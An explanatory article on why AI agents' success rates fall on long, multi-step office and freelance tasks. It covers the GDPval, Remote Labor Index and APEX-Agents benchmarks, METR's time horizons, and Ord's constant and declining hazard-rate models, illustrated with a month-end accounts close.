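# How AI agents' performance falls off on multi-step economic tasks

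## Multi-step work and how agents are compared with human experts

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet program or a command line, to work through many steps without a person directing each one. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop is called its scaffold. Since 2025 several organisations have tested agents on paid office work by giving them assignments that human professionals have also done, and the results vary enormously by type of assignment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, report that in the best scores of February 2026 agents did at least as well as a professional on 74% of the tasks in one collection of office work, but on 4% of the projects in a collection of freelance commissions. By November the freelance figure had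 reached 41%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article on the latest rankings.

Preparing a price quote for a client is close to a single task, while a freelance commission may require a 3D model, five animations of it and a set of files that must all be consistent. Agents fail much more often on assignments like the commission, and researchers disagree about why. Some think small errors accumulate with every step, while others think length matters less than the particular skills the work requires. Others blame the links between the parts or the way the work was divided. Evaluating these explanations requires a few terms and a way to compare an agent with a person.

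### A month-end accounts close

At the end of each month, a company's bookkeeper updates the records, checks them and turns them into a report for the managers. Suppose this job, the month-end close, has eight parts that each take a skilled bookkeeper one hour.

| | Subtask (one hour each) | Needs the results of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the bank statement to the cash records | none |
| 2 | Enter suppliers' invoices | none |
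| 3 | Match customers' payments to sales invoices | 1 |
| 4 | Enter wages and expense claims | none |
| 5 | Estimate costs for goods and services that have arrived without an invoice | 2 |
| 6 | Write down the value of equipment (depreciation) | 2 |
| 7 | Total all the accounts and correct discrepancies (the trial balance) | 1 to 6 |
| 8 | Write the report for the managers | 7 |

Each row is a subtask, a part of the assignment with its own result. One subtask depends on another if it needs the other's correct result. Subtask 6 depends on subtask 2, because a laptop the company bought this month appears in the suppliers' invoices before anyone adds it to the equipment list. Subtasks 2 and 4 don't depend on each other, so two people could do them at the same time.

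When subtasks depend on earlier ones, a small mistake can spoil a lot of otherwise sound work. Suppose an agent enters a £6,000 invoice twice in subtask 2. The trial balance in subtask 7 still balances, because double-entry bookkeeping records every amount on two sides and the duplicate adds £6,000 to both. The report in subtask 8 then understates the month's profit by £6,000, even though subtask 8 itself was done correctly.

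All eight subtasks read or change the same ledger. Information or resources that several subtasks or agents use are their shared state, which in most offices also includes calendars, budgets and folders of files. Coordination means keeping dependent subtasks, or agents working at the same time, consistent with one another. If one agent enters invoices while another calculates depreciation, the second may read the equipment list before the laptop is on it. A fixed order of work, a lock on the ledger or a message between the two agents would prevent this, but each takes time and somebody has to think of it.

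The table shows one decomposition of the close, meaning one way to split it into subtasks. A manager could instead divide the work by department, or give subtasks 1 and 3 to the same agent because both need the bank statement. A single agent also has to decompose the work, at least to decide what to do first and what to check before continuing. Autonomous execution means that the agent carries the close from the instruction to the finished report without human help. An agent that completes seven subtasks and then waits for the bookkeeper to resolve a discrepancy has not executed the close autonomously, even though it has saved seven hours.

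### Experts' working time as the scale of difficulty

The whole close takes a skilled person eight hours and each subtask takes one. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human times of this sort as its scale of difficulty. It collects tasks, most of them in software, attaches to each the time that a skilled person needs, and runs an agent on all of them. The share of tasks that the agent completes, plotted against human time, is the agent's success curve. METR fits a smooth function to the successes and failures:

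S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task whose human time is t. The constant h is the 50% horizon, because when t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1, the denominator is 2 and S is one half. The constant β sets how steeply S falls as t increases. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of human time divides the odds by 2^β, or by 2 when β = 1.

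The 80% horizon is the t at which S(t) = 0.8. At that point (t/h)^β = 1/4, so t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of two hours. The three agents below are invented and all have the same 50% horizon.

| β | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 50% | 31% | 30 minutes |
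| 1 | 89% | 50% | 17% | 2 hours |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 4% | 4 hours |

An employer would find these agents very different. The agent in the bottom row is dependable on tasks that take a human a morning but almost useless on week-long ones. The agent in the top row fails a quarter of the time on hour-long tasks but still completes almost a third of the week-long ones. The 50% horizon alone doesn't show this difference. Employers may also want a success rate far above 80%, and the horizon shrinks fast as the required rate rises. With h at eight hours and β = 1, the agent reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a human about five minutes or less. Estimates that far out on the curve depend heavily on the assumed formula, because measuring a 1% failure rate would require a great many short tasks.

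An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours completes about half of the tasks that take people eight hours and fails the other half. The agent itself may finish one of these tasks in ten minutes. People often misread the horizon as the time for which an agent can work, or as the portion of a long job that it gets through. Whether the agent can close the accounts depends on many things besides how long the job takes people, including how many of its subtasks depend on one another.

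In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that evaluators tend to rely on tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, and that this favours clear-cut work over the messiness of real jobs. He credits METR with seeing the problem and working on it. In the accounts close, a script could confirm that the ledger balances and that the cash figure agrees with the bank statement, but it would be much harder to write one that could tell whether the managers' report explains the month sensibly.

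METR's method also assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* disputes this for the freelance projects in its benchmark, where agents are no less successful on projects that take people longer.

### Comparing finished work with a professional's

Another way to test agents is to give them tasks that professionals have already done and ask experts whether the agents' work is as good. OpenAI took this approach with GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them). According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, the agent plays an account manager at a medical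 equipment maker and must write a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices, following World Health Organization standards that it has to find on the web. Experts also did the tasks themselves, taking seven hours on average. At least two human judges then compare the agent's work with the professional's and either choose one or call a tie.

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are work that a client had paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI development. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some work from elsewhere and filtered the collection down to 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's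 deliverable. The projects lean towards design, video, audio and architecture, partly because evaluators must be able to inspect the result in a web viewer.

The projects are also long. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale AI's rankings page, gives a mean human time of 28.9 hours. The median is only 11.5 hours because a minority of very large commissions pulls the mean up, so the usual description of these projects as 29-hour jobs overstates the typical one. The freelancers reported these hours themselves. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that such reports may be biased, but note that the hours fit well with what the clients paid.

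Three evaluators judge each of the agent's deliverables by majority vote. They ask whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Because the evaluators use the professional's version as their reference, they know which work is the agent's, and a bias for or against AI work could affect the verdict.

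Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Nearly every deliverable in the first round failed, which makes this figure weaker evidence of reliable judgment, since two evaluators who rejected everything on sight would have agreed completely. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as agents' work gets more complex.

The researchers tried detailed checklists for each project but abandoned them because a logo or a floor plan could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators instead judge each deliverable as a whole.

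Mercor, an online hiring platform, instead grades agents in APEX-Agents with a rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote in advance. Urwin (2026), in *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents*, reports that more than 200 experts helped to devise the scenarios, prompts and grading criteria. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. One task is to model what shareholders would receive, in today's money, if a company became a real-estate investment trust. The agent finds the company's papers in a file system that also holds documents on unrelated companies and projects. About nine tasks in ten end in a written answer, which an AI model checks against the rubric, fact by fact. This method suits questions with definite answers better than design work such as a logo. The experts who timed a sample of the tasks took two hours on average.

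| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Source | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Mostly real freelance commissions | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them |
| Mean human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material for the agent | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Judge | Human experts, against a professional's work | Human evaluators, against a professional's work | An AI model, against an expert rubric |
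| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

### The scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved the 74% on GDPval. Judges preferred its work to the professional's on 60% of tasks and called a tie on another 14%. Brand and Burnham add the two together because some tasks, such as giving a correct price quote, leave little room to do better than a good professional. They also find a small bias in the agents' favour, because about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can look up what happened.

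Later results do not update that figure. OpenAI now reports results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this test in November. That gain does not show how often the model matches a professional.

Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own adaptation, GDPval-AA, and reports results in Elo points, the rating system used in competitive chess. When Brand and Burnham examined it, an AI model was comparing the agents' deliverables with each other, not with human work. In the September 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra also took 24 turns per task, compared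 with Sol's 45. A newer model can therefore do worse at office work than an older one, perhaps because it stops sooner, though Artificial Analysis did not test that explanation.

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest record over time. In October 2025, Manus, a commercial product, had the highest automation rate of the first six agents tested, at 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
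|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July entry for Fable 5, a rate of 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, is based on only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had finished. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in second place.

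The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's report of the leaderboard and is for the top model only. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%, and Fable 5.1, the winner's immediate predecessor, had 17.9%. For most of the leading agents, the rate in late 2026 was about one project in five. The Center for AI Safety reports a doubling every three months, which is consistent with the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year. At that pace the rate would pass 100% within two more doublings, so growth has to slow down soon. Agents also had more time and better software for each project in the later rounds, so the table reflects improvements in both the models and their working conditions.

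Mazeika and colleagues reviewed roughly 400 evaluations from the first round to see what had gone wrong. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%, with some deliverables having several of these faults. For example, agents handed in eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Most of the successes were in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects in November were still those with many files that have to fit together, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house.

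Scores on APEX-Agents started higher. Of the eight models Mercor tested first, Gemini 3 Flash did best with about 25%, and GPT-5.2 was the only other one above 20%. GPT-5.2 led in banking and consulting and Gemini 3 Flash led in law, but no model scored above 27.3% in any profession. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the top score to 30%. Several generations of models have come out since, and results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that this figure may well be out of date.

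Brand and Burnham give scores for all three benchmarks in the same month. Agents scored 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take a human two hours, 74% on GDPval, whose tasks take seven hours, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects take 29 hours. Scores therefore do not fall consistently as human time rises. Longer work could still be harder, since the benchmarks differ in almost everything else. Mercor used AI models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder during review, which would lower the scores at any length, and many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects call for 3D or video software that agents handle badly.

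### Can an AI model do the judging?

Because human evaluation is slow and costly, the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with a judge built from a leading AI agent. The judge opened both deliverables in the proper applications, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether the tested agent's version would pass. The researchers tuned the judge's threshold on four earlier agents until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models that had not been used in the tuning.

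| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, but its absolute figures were useless. The Center for AI Safety attributes the inaccurate figures to the fact that assessing a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and inspecting its geometry, which agents do poorly. For a brief that asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image from an image generator, which a judge will pass if it looks only at the picture, but the actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

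The tuning may have hidden the weakness. A threshold that reproduces an overall pass rate of 3.3% need not pass the same projects that people pass, and when almost every project fails, a judge can match the total even if it measures quality poorly. Newer models produce more work that looks finished, so the judge's ability to tell whether it is finished starts to matter.

OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with GDPval. According to the Center for AI Safety, GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. APEX-Agents uses an AI judge throughout, which Brand and Burnham think is reasonable because the rubrics consist of separate facts that a model can check in a text.

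### What the designs leave out

In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one fixed brief, works alone and hands in one set of results. Brand and Burnham point out that people seldom work like this. A bookkeeper closing the month would ask the sales manager about a payment that arrived without a reference, and would probably show the finance director a draft before finishing the report. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately excluded projects that require conversation with the client and jobs, such as project management, that require a team. No colleague changes the files in any of the benchmarks while the agent is working on them. The scores can therefore reflect how well an agent handles parts of its own deliverable that depend on each other, but they measure almost nothing about how it coordinates with other people.

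The tasks are also self-contained. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent only the material it needs, apart from what it may look up on the web. For the accounts close, that would mean a folder with the right bank statement, the right invoices and last month's figures, and whoever filled the folder would already have done part of the job. Brand and Burnham consider this less artificial for freelancers, who normally start with little background, than for office staff. To make the setting more realistic, APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects in the agent's file system. Brand and Burnham cannot say how closely this resembles the disorder of a real office.

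The benchmarks also mostly omit business context, meaning a company's general policies, processes and strategy. This context can change the correct answer. If the company treats any purchase under £500 as an ordinary cost, a £450 laptop never reaches the equipment list and the correct answer to subtask 6 changes, but nothing on the invoice indicates this rule. The benchmarks' designers also removed confidential and personal details from the data, which may make it simpler than the original.

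For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores would change how people in these professions work without replacing them. Workers would hand over more of the execution and spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. Epoch AI also grades the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info" in its catalogue of benchmarks, meaning that the institute lacks the information to reach a verdict.

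Epoch AI has since tried to restore some of the missing context by testing agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI systems some of his tasks, and they failed every one. In October the institute ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the institute's rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Mantell and Stewart concluded that AI could "not yet" take over the work.

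In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) went on to test six newer models, none of which met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. One of them was Fable 5.2, even though it matched professionals on 41.3% of the freelance commissions in the Remote Labor Index. Hong's tasks all came from a single research institute, which is a narrow basis for claims about office work in general.

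## The view that failure builds up with every step

The simplest explanation for why agents do worse on a whole freelance commission than on a price quote is that the commission has more steps. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, and a single mistake can spoil the result. An agent could therefore be very good at each step and still fail most long assignments.

### Small errors over many steps

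Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, as long as everything before it is right. Its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and its chance of getting n steps right is

success = p^n

The agent succeeds half the time when p^n = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln 0.5, so

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps at which success falls to one half | Chance of completing 100 steps |
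|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When errors are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that halves its errors can take on work twice as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes tests of short tasks misleading. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on single steps, which looks like slowing progress, but the length of task the agent can take on grows tenfold. A 2023 slide by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions.

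An agent that gets each of the eight subtasks in the month-end accounts close right 95% of the time would get the whole close right in 66% of months (0.95^8). To get the whole close right in 95% of months, it would need to get each subtask right 99.4% of the time.

The 66% figure depends on the subtasks failing independently. If each subtask failed in 5% of months but no two failed in the same month, only 60% of closes would succeed. If all the failures fell in the same months, perhaps because the bank had changed the format of its statements, 95% would succeed. The figure also depends on nobody correcting mistakes, although the trial balance exists partly to catch them. An agent that found and fixed half its errors would raise the success rate to 97.5% for each subtask and 82% for the whole close.

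### A half-life for agents

Anyone who applies the formula has to decide what counts as a step. Matching the bank statement to the cash records might be one step or two hundred. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) avoids this choice by tying the risk of failure to the time a human would need for the task. He borrows the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far.

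Ord supposes that this rate is constant for every minute of work that a human would need. The success curve is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is human time and h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so the 50% horizon becomes the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours has a 50% chance of completing the accounts close and a 92% chance on each one-hour subtask, and 0.92 multiplied by itself eight times gives back roughly 50%. The result is the same if someone divides the close into sixteen half-hour parts.

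Ord's model explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work by carrying on. In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

It also makes the testable prediction that, for any required success rate q, the horizon is ln q / ln 0.5 times the half-life. For 80% the multiplier is 0.32, so an agent with a half-life of eight hours should have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. For 99% it is about 1/70, which gives the same agent a horizon of about seven minutes. When Ord wrote, the horizons METR measured were doubling every seven months, and he estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

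Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had also been doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. This would happen if better models cut the hazard rate by the same factor throughout a task, though, as Ord says, the rate would not have to be constant.

### Testing the prediction

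METR estimates both horizons for the models it tests. Ord reports the two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's shortform*, a running thread of forum posts, gives those for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio (Ord predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 20 min | 1 h 32 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.18 |
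| Claude Opus 4.5 (old suite) | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

All five ratios are below 0.32. Ord considered the first ratio close enough, given the noise in the data, but the ratio for Opus 4.5 is far below that. Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours, but was only 80% reliable on tasks that take them less than half an hour.

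The ratios are less direct evidence than they seem, because METR derives both horizons from one fitted curve. Some were also too low because of a modelling mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026. According to tdko, the correction cut recent 50% horizons by 10–20% and raised the 80% horizons slightly. Opus 4.5 would still not fit the prediction. Even if its 50% horizon were 20% shorter, its 80% horizon would have to be about 74 minutes, almost three times METR's estimate.

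OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a separate check, with success rates for coding agents on the company's own research work. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the task length would square the success rate, giving 21%, but agents succeeded on 35% of tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, where squaring predicts 5%. Success fell with task length, but much more slowly than a constant hazard rate implies.

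OpenAI estimated these rates itself, and the two groups of tasks may contain different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If the longer group contained more monitoring, its success rate would be higher than length alone would make it.

### The limits of METR's tasks

METR's figures are less reliable for very long tasks, where the rival curves differ most. Its January 2026 suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite. METR had measured how long people take for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

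The best models soon solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show the limits of their ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview therefore reflects the limits of the tasks as much as the model's ability.

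METR also distinguishes one long task from many short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR's horizons describe this kind of connected work. The accounts close only partly fits that description, since three of its eight subtasks need no earlier results.

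Very few of METR's tasks are "punishing", according to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent working on them can usually try something, see it fail and try again. In an accounts department, a wrong payment may leave the bank before anyone notices. The agent has fewer chances to undo errors in some office work, so they could build up faster there than METR's curves suggest.

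METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest capability measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand from the news site The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Testing Ord's ratio would also require the 80% horizon, which the ratio predicts to be about 13 hours for a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

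Some of the new tasks require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When a model fails at such a task, the cause is not obviously a mistake at one step out of many.

### A hazard rate that falls

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate as his best guess. He had seen an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard rate rise or fall. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

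S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The parameter κ (kappa) determines how the hazard rate changes with task length. If κ = 1, the formula reduces to Ord's original, in which the rate is constant. If κ is above 1, the rate rises with task length, as it does for ageing machines. If κ is below 1, the rate falls, so each further hour adds less risk than the one before.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones and 0.37 for the humans who had attempted METR's tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts the result because it was consistent across models, though he notes that a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit at least as well.

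Ord writes k for this quantity. Here, κ is the shape of a curve fitted across many different tasks, and k is the shape within a single task. A k above 1 means that the hazard rate rises as the agent works through the task. The two can differ because a mix of easy and hard tasks may produce a κ below 1 even if the hazard rate is constant within each task, so success curves alone cannot show how the hazard rate changes within a task.

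The table gives the success rates that follow from different values of κ when the 50% horizon is eight hours.

| κ | 1-hour task | 40-hour task | 160-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 3% | 0.0001% | 2 h 35 min | 7 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 82% | 16% | 1.5% | 1 h 13 min | 25 seconds |
| 0.37 (humans) | 73% | 28% | 12% | 22 minutes | 0.3 seconds |

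With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to most of METR's pairs than the constant-hazard ratio of 0.32. The lower κ raises the chance of success on very long tasks and reduces it on short ones. An agent with κ = 0.6 is about five times as likely to complete a week-long task as it would be under a constant hazard, but an employer who requires 99% success can assign it almost no work.

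Whether the hazard rate is constant also affects how practical it is to keep retrying a task. If a client can quickly recognise a good result, an agent can repeat the 40-hour task until it succeeds. This would take 32 attempts on average with a constant hazard rate, and about six with κ = 0.6. Even six may be too many if each deliverable takes a day to check.

Hamilton's analysis has not settled which curve is right. Ord reports that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differ greatly at the extremes, where the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's formula does. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards all 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. He was also puzzled by the result for Opus 4.5. The gap between its two horizons led him to expect a κ close to the human value,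 and a Weibull curve through just those two points would need a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's fit gave it a κ similar to those of other agents.

### Are humans better at long tasks?

The human κ of 0.37 suggests that people's success falls off more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. Ord had noticed this in METR's data before Hamilton's analysis. People completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and still managed more than 20% at around 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would have left them with 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12. (Ord's own essay gives 12.5% and 6.25%, which halves the success rate at each doubling where his rule requires squaring it. The correct numbers make his point stronger.)

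One possible reason the hazard rate appears to fall in METR's human data is that people notice and repair their earlier mistakes. Another is that METR's curve combines people of different ability, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose half the participants have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Together they complete 72% of one-hour tasks, 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of 20-hour tasks. From ten hours on, almost all the successes come from the stronger half, so the group's success rate falls at that half's pace. The combined curve therefore shows a falling hazard rate, even though each participant's hazard rate is constant.

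Taken literally, the human figure gives strange results for both long and short tasks. With κ at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, experts would complete only 10% of week-long tasks and 2% of month-long ones, yet professionals regularly finish month-long projects. An expert with an eight-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a third of a second.

The way METR counted failures explains part of this. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a human attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or was still working after eight hours. Participants received extra pay for speed or success. A contractor can give up on an unfamiliar problem more easily than an accountant who has to close the books by Friday and can ask a colleague for help. The human curve is useful for comparison with agents on the same tasks,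 but it is a poor guide to how often experts finish long projects at work.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else has made

Success curves come from tasks that mix planning, knowledge and execution, but Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or prior knowledge, so any failure was a failure to carry out simple instructions repeatedly.

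In the first experiments, two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the p^n formula, this corresponds to about 95% success per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped soon after the start. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task hardly seems to need a large model.

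Accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on. The conversation was getting longer, which is known to hurt performance, but it was also filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the model's conversation history to contain anywhere from no wrong totals to a large share of them, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But the large models also became less accurate as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

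Self-conditioning doesn't change p^n, because if the first mistake is fatal, later ones make no difference. It matters when the agent could still recover, because the first mistake then makes another more likely when the agent needs to be careful. In the accounts close, an agent that has entered one invoice twice might make further errors when it looks back at its muddled ledger, and the bookkeeper reviewing the work would have more than one error to find.

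The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that "think", meaning they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, and suggest this as one possible explanation. Training that rewards correct results may be another. Telling a model to check its earlier work helped much less, because the checking used up space and introduced new mistakes. Showing the model only the last few turns did help, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the next step needs, unlike in bookkeeping, where older invoices still matter.

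In a further test, models received many words at once and had to return the sum in a single turn. The researchers looked for the longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

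The last column uses the p^n formula, which assumes a constant success rate per step. On that assumption, GPT-5's rate is less than 0.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long. This is probably the best illustration of how much a small gain in reliability per step can increase the length of task a model can handle.

Keeping a running total is very different from office work, where an agent would use a spreadsheet to do the sum, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They admit that judging whether a step in such a run was correct is subjective.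 Even by their count, most failures in each test had other causes.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the leading models of 2026. Most of those newer models think before they act, so the study's results for thinking models are the better guide to them. However, the evidence that thinking removes self-conditioning comes only from the Qwen3 family. Sinha and colleagues say that their findings are observations about current models and might change with further training.

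## The view that task length matters little for most office work

Some researchers think that AI agents' tendency to do worse on longer tasks is mostly confined to software. In other office work, they argue, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. The opposing argument is that errors accumulate with every step, so agents should do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives this as a reason for using human time as the scale, because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps.

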